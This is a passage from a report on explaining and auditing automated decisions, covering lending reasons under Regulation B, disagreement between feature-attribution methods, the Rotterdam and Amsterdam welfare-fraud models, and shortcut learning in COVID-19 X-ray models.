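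UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the results on seven-point scales. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute much of this to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

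There is a good case for welcoming this, because appeals take money and time, and a person who understands why a sound ruling went against them may reasonably decide to accept it. The Dutch regulator similarly tells organisations that clear explanations can prevent unnecessary objections. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations show people that the court takes their concerns seriously, which has some value whatever the result.

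But details of the experiment partly support Metikoš's worry about a "procedural sedative". A description of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. Such a description contains nothing about the person's own case, so it gives them little help in judging whether the ruling against them was right. Most of the effect therefore does not seem to depend on people learning the reasons for their own result. If people appeal less because they feel respected, a considerate explanation could also discourage them from appealing a mistaken ruling. Drawing on older research on procedural justice, Metikoš similarly argues that people can value a procedure that seems fair even when they have no influence on the outcome, which leaves them open to manipulation.

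The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because its participants only imagined a ruling and had nothing at stake. Even with an explanation, their average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Evidence from real cases is also missing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the individuals whose cases went through them.

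The reported results also compare kinds of explanation but don't compare sound rulings with mistaken ones, which matter most for contestation. A more informative experiment would plant an error in half of the rulings, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and count how many people in each group appealed. Explanations would be doing what the CJEU intended if they discouraged appeals against sound rulings and encouraged appeals against mistaken ones. If they discouraged both equally, courts and companies could use them to raise trust while leaving more of their own errors uncorrected.

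## Tests of whether explanations name the right reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out how lenders must comply. Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, summarises its rules on refusals as of November 2026. A lender that refuses credit must send written notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days.

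Under the American rule, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be the principal ones, and they must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. This makes the rule easier in principle to test than the European right to "meaningful information", because a named factor either led to the refusal or did not. But the methods lenders can use to find the reasons often give different results, and researchers have had to work out what counts as a right answer.

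### The US rule and its status in 2026

A lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of the lender's internal standards, but the notice can still be very brief. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes official commentary that lets a lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender does not have to describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant. An applicant may therefore receive a correct list of reasons and still not know what to change.

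The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, though it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. It accepts more than one way of selecting reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. An invented scorecard shows how much the choice of method can matter.

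| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Card balances | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 15 | 18 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 20 points short on card balances and 10 short on payment history, so card balances are the main reason. Payment history becomes the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, because the applicant is then 25 points short on it and 15 short on card balances. The notice could list every factor if there were only three, but with several hundred, the choice of comparison group would determine which reasons the applicant hears about. For a scorecard that only adds up points, these shortfalls equal the SHAP values measured against the same group, so American lenders were choosing a comparison group long before SHAP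 existed.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB warned lenders against giving reasons so broad or vague that they obscure the real one.

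The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Lenders lost an official interpretation of the rule, but the rule itself did not change and has no exception for complicated models.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices. The most contested change removes "disparate impact", the theory that a lender can break the law through a policy that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

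Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that four organisations have sued to overturn the amendments, arguing that the CFPB exceeded its authority. In late August, Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported that the case was proceeding on a lengthy schedule. If the amendments stand, statistics about groups will probably matter less in federal credit cases, and applicants who suspect discrimination will depend more on the reasons given for their own refusals.

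Some states are going further than the federal rule. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Testing commercial tools on lending models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, and researchers at Stanford University tested whether software can identify the principal reasons for a complicated lending model's decisions. They first published the results in 2022 as *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending*. They tested open-source methods alongside commercial tools submitted by seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. SolasAI is also one of the four organisations now suing the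 CFPB.

The researchers built their own models to predict default from credit bureau data. These ranged from logistic regression, a traditional and fairly transparent technique, to neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. The researchers then used each tool to identify the inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

The researchers didn't have a set of correct explanations to compare against, so they tested the tools' explanations against the models. They changed the inputs that a tool had named and measured how far the predicted risk of default moved. If the tool had found inputs that mattered, changing them should move the prediction more than changing inputs picked at random. The researchers called this property fidelity, which is the same idea as faithfulness. They also compared the reasons that different tools gave for the same applicant.

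Some tools could reliably identify inputs that mattered, even in the complex models. Others did noticeably worse, and no tool was best at every task. The quality of an explanation therefore depended on which tool the lender chose, how the lender used it, and how complicated the model was.

The tools often named different inputs for the same person, even when both tools did well on fidelity. This is probably because credit files contain many overlapping measures. The total owed on cards, the share of the credit limit in use and the number of cards near their limit all rise together, so two tools can name different measures that both affect the prediction. The disagreement does little harm if the lender translates both measures into "card balances too high", but it matters more when they would appear in the notice as different reasons.

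These results are good evidence against the view that complex lending models cannot be explained. They are weaker evidence about the explanations refused applicants receive. Changing the inputs that a tool names shows that those inputs matter, but not whether the tool left out more important ones. This test is the closest these tools come to the kind of error rate a court may ask for. The companies also knew that researchers were comparing their products and had a strong incentive to find the most revealing answer, an incentive that a lender accused of discrimination does not share.

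### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of explanation methods disagreeing with each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 said they often ran into explanations that disagreed.

The study then compared six feature attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods. The researchers ran them on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

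Four measures of agreement compare the inputs that two explanation methods rank highest. Suppose one method's top three are savings, debt and age, in that order, and another's are debt, savings and address. The lists share two of three inputs, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. No input holds the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0. *Sign agreement* counts the shared inputs to which both methods assign the same direction of effect on the output, and *signed rank agreement* counts only those that also hold the same position. Two further measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs. Feature agreement probably matters most for a refusal notice, because applicants need to know the main reasons more than their exact order.

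The methods often disagreed, and they tended to disagree more as the models became more complex. They also disagreed markedly on text, where every word is an input and many words could rank near the top. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs, where both used patches of the image instead of single pixels.

Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a model's income prediction for one person. The model was a boosted tree that used 12 facts about the person. One version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals assigned the largest share to the ninth.

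The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. As with the refused loan, each may correctly answer a slightly different question. But an applicant cannot tell from a notice listing "principal reasons" which question the lender's method answered.

Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the data scientists' reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, and nearly a quarter cited a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky in an investigation, because when a model relies on something it shouldn't, the faithful explanation is the one that looks wrong.

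In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable. The interviews suggest that once a system met these requirements, whether people trusted and used it still depended on how easily they could understand it. An explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful, so firms responding to this preference have little reason to look for the more faithful method.

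### An impossibility theorem

Feature attribution can fail at some tasks no matter how carefully people choose the method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine a question that a refused applicant would probably ask, which is whether the score would rise or fall if a given input went up a little.

Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. With a linear method, if one model is the sum of two others, each of its shares is the sum of the corresponding shares for those two models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

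A model with a single input can show the problem. Suppose a lender scores people only on their savings. The reference applicant has no savings and scores 50, while the real applicant has $10,000 and scores 60. Any complete method must attribute the full 10-point increase to savings. The applicant wants to know whether another $1,000 would help.

Suppose there are two possible models. In the first, someone with $11,000 in savings scores 62. In the second, the score dips just above $10,000, and the same savings give a score of 58. The models agree on the scores of the reference applicant and the real one, so savings receive a share of +10 in both. If the applicant takes +10 to mean that more savings would help, they are right about the first model and wrong about the second. Any other reading of the number also fails for one of the two models.

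The theorem extends this to many inputs and to a large family of models. It applies when the possible models are flexible enough for their scores to change near the applicant without changing much elsewhere, as neural networks are. For such models, no rule for reading the shares can guarantee better results than guessing. Each rule has one success rate for cases where the score rises and another for cases where it does not. In the worst case, the two rates add up to no more than 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

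This result limits what attributions can guarantee, but they may still be useful for some models a bank might build. It is compatible with the FinRegLab results, which came from particular lending models. The +10 attribution does not show that the score always rises with savings. If the lender could show this, it would rule out the second model and answer the applicant's question.

Anyone with access to the system can also get around the theorem with a rerun test, simply by entering $11,000 and reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend first defining the question exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it.

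### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Someone refused a loan usually can't run the lender's system, so they have to rely on what the lender says. Bordt and colleagues call such a setting adversarial, because the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. In a cooperative setting, both want the most useful explanation. For example, a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its results.

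An explanation has to be true to be useful, whether people want to contest a decision or judge if they can trust it. A human expert who deals with the same people over many years has a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would eventually damage the relationship. A single loan refusal creates no such incentive.

Many explanations fit the same decision, as the refused loan showed, and the provider chooses which one the applicant sees. The provider also chooses the model.

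Bordt and colleagues ran several small experiments on how the choice of model affects explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model had made it. On the German credit data, they used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical applicant, and fewer than half of these also worked for another model. A bank could have sound technical reasons to use either model, but its choice would still change the explanations it gives applicants.

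They also compared a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with the same kind of classifier trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A plausible-looking explanation is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a real pattern, though the explanations could still be accurate, since each describes its own model.

A provider can also deliberately make an explanation misleading, but the argument holds even if the provider only selects a convenient explanation from several true ones. Such an explanation would not contradict the refusal, whereas the account CK received of her credit score did.

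The argument is strong, but applies more to some decisions than to others. Bordt and colleagues note that for some individuals, different methods give very similar explanations. If a bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the methods have little room to differ, and the commentary on Regulation B requires the bank to name that factor. The provider has the most freedom to choose an explanation when many inputs each contribute a little, or when they overlap.

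### Ways to limit the provider's choice

Fixing the method and the reference before anyone applies, as Hinns and colleagues recommend for counterfactuals, would stop a lender from looking at a particular refusal and picking the most convenient explanation. But a lender that fixes them itself could still choose a method that tends to play down whatever it would prefer not to discuss. The remedy works better if a regulator chooses the method and reference, or at least receives the lender's choice in advance.

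A fixed reference can also be a poor one. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tests two standard ways of filling in missing inputs on a model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but they were often wrong about "plot" and "but". The replacement words themselves affected the model's output. In one variant of the sentence, replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the model's probability of a negative review from about 3% to 51%. Lu's ranking of what mattered came from testing rankings that researchers had suggested, so it is also open to dispute. Still, the example shows that everyone could follow the same procedure and get the same kind of misleading answer.

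Under the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026, the provider still chooses the explanation but has to state the limits within which it holds. The group of six includes Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, two of the critics who made the argument about adversarial settings.

One of Günther and colleagues' cards is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. They show that the doctor can be wrong to infer from SHAP values how the predicted risk would change with a patient's age. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while the value for a 53-year-old is about zero, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers varied only the age of one patient whose neighbours in the data showed a similar upward pattern, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had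 also changed the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise.

To prepare the card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each patient's age and records how the predictions change. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor should read the values in the natural way only if the band is narrow. The impossibility theorem rules out getting this information from the SHAP values alone, but the card can include it because the provider has in effect rerun the model and reported the results.

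Günther and colleagues also prove that such limits can make explanations of complex models informative, in the sense of their earlier paper. A counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a region in which the advice holds. SHAP values become informative if they stay nearly constant across a region that real cases fall into. A very small region would meet the mathematical conditions but be useless to an applicant, though the card would at least show how small it is.

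A lender can still cherry-pick the counterfactual on a card, but in issuing the card it makes a claim that others can refute. If the lender is still using the same model and refuses someone who meets all the stated conditions, the card was wrong. Consumer groups could collect such cases without access to the system.

The cards are still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether applicants or doctors understand them better than ordinary explanations. The paper suggests that they could help companies meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

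Marques-Silva and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but giving a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. An input then gets credit only when adding it to a set completes the guarantee. For the refused loan applicant, a refusal is guaranteed only if both low income and high debt are fixed, so each gets 1/2 and address history gets 0. An input always gets 0 if it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the decision. This removes the paradoxes that led to the proposal.

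They compared the new scores with ordinary SHAP values on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They found essentially no correlation between the two rankings, using a measure of agreement that put most weight on the top three inputs.

This doesn't establish that the new ranking is the right one, because it measures something different from what SHAP measures. The new measure may well be better for a refusal notice. But checking every possible combination of inputs takes too long for large models, so the software checks only a sample of cases, and its guarantees hold only for that sample. A provider that chooses the sample regains some freedom over the result. Unless a regulator requires the new definition, it also gives the provider one more defensible method to choose from.

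The most thorough remedy is to avoid needing a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, although they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

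The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and the finance professionals Evite and colleagues interviewed would not give up accuracy. How much accuracy a lender would lose depends on the data. Evite and colleagues cite finance research in which some interpretable models performed very well with little loss of accuracy, and they note that such models remain common in regulated lending because auditors can check them easily. It would be reasonable to require a lender that wants to use a complex model to show how much better the model performs on the lender's own applicants.

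Even a simple scorecard leaves the lender some choice, as the example with card balances and payment history shows, but that choice is small and visible. Anyone who has the points table and the averages can recompute the shortfalls and check whether the notice lists the largest ones. A regulator could remove the choice by requiring lenders to compare refused applicants with those who only just passed, since that comparison comes closest to showing what kept the applicant from getting the loan.

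## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, examined from the inside

In 2022 journalists obtained the complete model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED could run the model as often as they liked and change any input. People who are refused a loan can rarely get this kind of access. The journalists published their results in March 2023.

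### How the city chose people to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them by a risk score between 0 and 1, which came from a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, officials referred the top tenth for investigation. In practice the city investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, and it might skip someone it had investigated the year before.

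In some investigations, investigators only checked bank statements or proof of address. In others, they visited people's homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led the city to reduce or stop people's benefits or demand large repayments.

The model used 315 inputs. They included age, sex, district and language skills, but also the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city, and caseworkers' opinions of their appearance. An advisory committee of the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit later reviewed these inputs. Its report, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), points out that caseworkers' free-text notes entered the model only as a yes or no for whether a note existed, so a kind note and a critical one counted the same.

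The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, to assign a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The model added up the numbers from all the trees and converted the total into the risk score. Because a single tree could use sex, then children, then debts, the effect of each input depended on the others, as it did for the refused loan. But with 315 inputs, there were too many combinations to list in a table.

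The city trained the model on data about people it had already investigated, labelling each person by whether they had broken the rules. Deliberate fraud and honest mistakes received the same label.

### Getting the model

The journalists sent more than 100 records requests to public bodies across Europe. Rotterdam was the most open. It released the code that trained the model, the list of inputs with their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But nobody could calculate a score without the file containing the 500 finished trees, which the city withheld for about a year.

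The city argued that people could use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that most of the inputs were hard for people to change and that age was the most influential. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), an account by a member of the team, describes a hearing in September 2022 at which the chair of the appeals committee asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) adds that the city faced possible court action.

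The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts showing how each input was distributed, and the journalists found real records in the code behind the charts. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake and asked the journalists to delete them. The journalists kept them for their analysis and planned to delete them after publication. The experiment would have been possible without the records, but the results would have been less robust.

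Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the model only six years after the city began using it. By then the city had stopped using it, so the findings came too late to spare anyone an investigation.

### Two ways to compare women and men

The first test compares real groups. It asks whether equal shares of women and men have scores in the top tenth, a condition known as statistical parity:

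P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that a person counts as high risk, G is the group the person belongs to, and P is the share of that group that counts as high risk. By definition, a tenth of all people in the data count as high risk. If 17% of a group counts as high risk, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

The second test is a rerun test on the whole data set. The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and ran both through the model. Every person then had two scores, and only sex could account for the difference between them. This checks for controlled statistical parity:

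P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for all the person's other characteristics, which are the same in both copies. Some inputs have to change together. For example, a person recorded as a parent must also have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data, which they built into their copies.

An invented example shows why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the score for being a woman and subtracts 0.04 for having passed a Dutch exam, which 75% of women and 50% of men have done. On average, the two effects change women's scores by 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 and men's by −0.02. The first test compares these averages, so it shows women scoring 0.01 higher. The second shows a difference of 0.02 because it compares each woman with a man who has the same exam result.

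Neither test is enough alone. The first cannot show whether sex itself or another difference between women and men raised the scores. The second cannot detect discrimination through a proxy, an input that stands in for another characteristic. If the city had removed sex from the inputs, the two copies would have been identical and the test would have found no difference, even if the model had relied on a characteristic found mostly in women.

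### What the tests found

| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women score 0.01 higher on average | People score almost 0.02 higher as women |
| Parenthood | Parents over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
| Dutch language requirement | High risk almost twice as common among people who have not met it | High risk more than 1.5 times as common as when everyone met it 720 days ago |
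| Age | Scores fall with age | The average score varies between 0.45 and 0.559 |

As in the invented example, being a woman raised the score, but other characteristics that differ between women and men hid about half of the effect. High scores were 1.25 times as common with everyone set to female as with everyone set to male. The journalists also ran both tests on artificial data generated to resemble the real records. The first test's result was reversed, with men slightly more likely to count as high risk, but the second test still showed a clear penalty for women. Someone who saw only which people the model had flagged might have concluded that it disadvantaged men.

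For parents, the tests differ in the opposite direction. Only a small part of their over-representation came from parenthood itself, and most came from other characteristics that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

Rotterdam's own evaluation had already ranked age as the most important input, with nearly three times the impact of the next. But this kind of ranking doesn't show whether being older raises or lowers a person's score. The tests showed that younger people scored higher.

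About 20 inputs concerned language, and the journalists considered these the closest proxy for ethnicity in the data. High scores were about 2.2 times as common when they set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, has found that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented among the high scores, so the effect did not fall on every minority. Many records had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and people with that code were over-represented.

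The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. When they set everyone in the data set to match the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% counted as high risk, over five times as many as when they set everyone to match a single Dutch man. They had chosen the profiles partly from interviews with people the city had investigated, and partly from the inputs they had already found to raise scores. The fivefold difference is therefore between two extremes, and is much larger than the gap between typical migrants and typical Dutch recipients.

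These results are outputs of the model itself, so they do not raise the question of faithfulness that SHAP and LIME explanations do. Other people can check them because the journalists published the model, their scripts and the artificial data. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this material to train new versions of the model. Giving some records less weight in training reduced the differences between the journalists' profiles, but the thesis could not test how this affected accuracy.

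### Were the scores right?

The city withheld the labels that recorded who had broken the rules, citing privacy. The journalists could therefore show that women scored higher than men, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often. If women on welfare broke the rules more often than men, an accurate model would give them higher scores. Even with the labels, the journalists might not have been able to tell, because the labels covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. Some of those investigations began with anonymous tips or targeted a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

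The training data also differed from the population the model scored. About half the people in the data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative data set of the same size would have contained about 880. The model relied most on age but had very few young people to learn from. The journalists took their threshold for high risk from these data, in which scores were higher than among welfare recipients generally. When they used an estimate of the real threshold instead, nearly half the people in the data set counted as high risk when given the migrant mother's profile.

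As with other rerun tests, some of the altered profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child, may match no real person. The journalists' results also apply only to the version used in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year. About 70% of the inputs were the same as in the 2017 and 2018 version.

The city evaluated the model and found it 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If a random check finds a problem in 21% of cases, the model would find one in about 32%, so roughly two in three of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is small for a system that used people's relationships and appearance against them.

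### The city's response

A Rotterdam alderman had told Dutch public radio and television that there was no bias in the model's input or output. After seeing the journalists' results, the city accepted their overall findings and said its own testing had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before abandoning the model in 2021, and it now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The training code included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

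Outsiders had raised some of the same concerns without access to the model. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy, and that people called in for a review could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare policy could have recognised the bias from the list of inputs before the city used the model. They are probably right about the risk, but the list could not have shown that sex had a smaller effect than age, or that most of the effect for parents came from other inputs. A city defending its model can dispute a suspicion about an input more easily than a measured effect.

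El Aazani and colleagues concluded that the city could not meaningfully explain to people why the model had selected them. At best, it could tell them how many of the model's decision trees had selected them for their age and how many for their living arrangements, so objecting was practically impossible. The researchers advised cities to use simpler models and to tell people the exact criteria that had led to their selection.

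They also warned that simple profiles can discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used simple rules to select students for checks on their grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how these rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, for which the Dutch government apologised in 2024.

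### Amsterdam tries a readable model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, and followed most of the advice critics of such systems give. Smart Check screened new applications for welfare, and staff investigated those it flagged. It used only 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

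The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that gives each input its own curve:

total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each function f is a curve built from many small trees that use only one input. A reader can look up an applicant's assets on the relevant curve and see how much they added to the total, which the model then converts into a score between 0 and 1. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs. Without these terms, the model has no joint effects that attribution methods could divide among the inputs in different ways.

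Lighthouse Reports also examined this system, with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But this time the journalists had the number of correct and mistaken flags in each group, which Rotterdam had refused to give them.

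According to the Lighthouse Reports analysis, the first version of Smart Check was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by three measures and to Dutch applicants by a fourth.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
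| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

When the groups really differ in the share of applications that need investigating, adjusting the model generally cannot make all four measures equal. Suppose 50 out of 100 applications in one group need it and 20 out of 100 in another, and the model catches 80% of these in both groups while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. In the first group it makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 20% of its flags are wrong. In the second it makes 16 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, so half are wrong. The city therefore had to choose one measure, and it chose the second in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

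By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Nationality was not an input, so changing only an applicant's nationality would not have affected the score. The bias could only have come through the remaining 15 inputs, and reading their curves would not have revealed it. The city found it by having investigators re-examine the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, and counting the mistakes in each group.

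To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and the need for investigation, so the model was less likely to use other inputs as a substitute for nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, but the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked, grew wider.

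### The pilot and its end

Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on real applicants in 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding those that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the original bias.

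More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the excess of flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, for example, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But in samples of that size, a difference of a dozen cases in either direction would not be unusual, even if the model treated men and women equally.

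This gives some support to Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, who wanted about another year of testing. But the tests would have continued on real applicants, and de Koning acknowledged that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

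A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. It argued in 2022 that using an algorithm to screen every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection concerns whether the city should score applicants at all, so making the model easy to read does not address it.

The government's public register of algorithms marks Smart Check as out of use. The city last changed its entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, in September 2025, but the entry still includes claims from before the pilot that the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treats most groups more equally. Readers would get an accurate description of the inputs but a misleading one of the results.

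Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers decide which applications to investigate. The city had found in its own analysis that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, and nobody had tried to correct that. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

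## Medical image models that relied on the wrong signs

In Rotterdam, journalists could measure how much a person's sex mattered by changing one field in every record. A chest X-ray has no such fields, and the model receives only the brightness of each pixel, which means nothing by itself. So an investigator has to work out what the model is picking up before testing whether it matters.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way and concluded that most of this accuracy came from signs other than those of lung disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The fullest account of the work is DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

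### How the data gave the answer away

Because COVID-19 was new, few X-rays of infected patients were available, so many groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. The researchers copied this design by combining 408 X-rays from an online repository of COVID-19 cases, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from a single American hospital.

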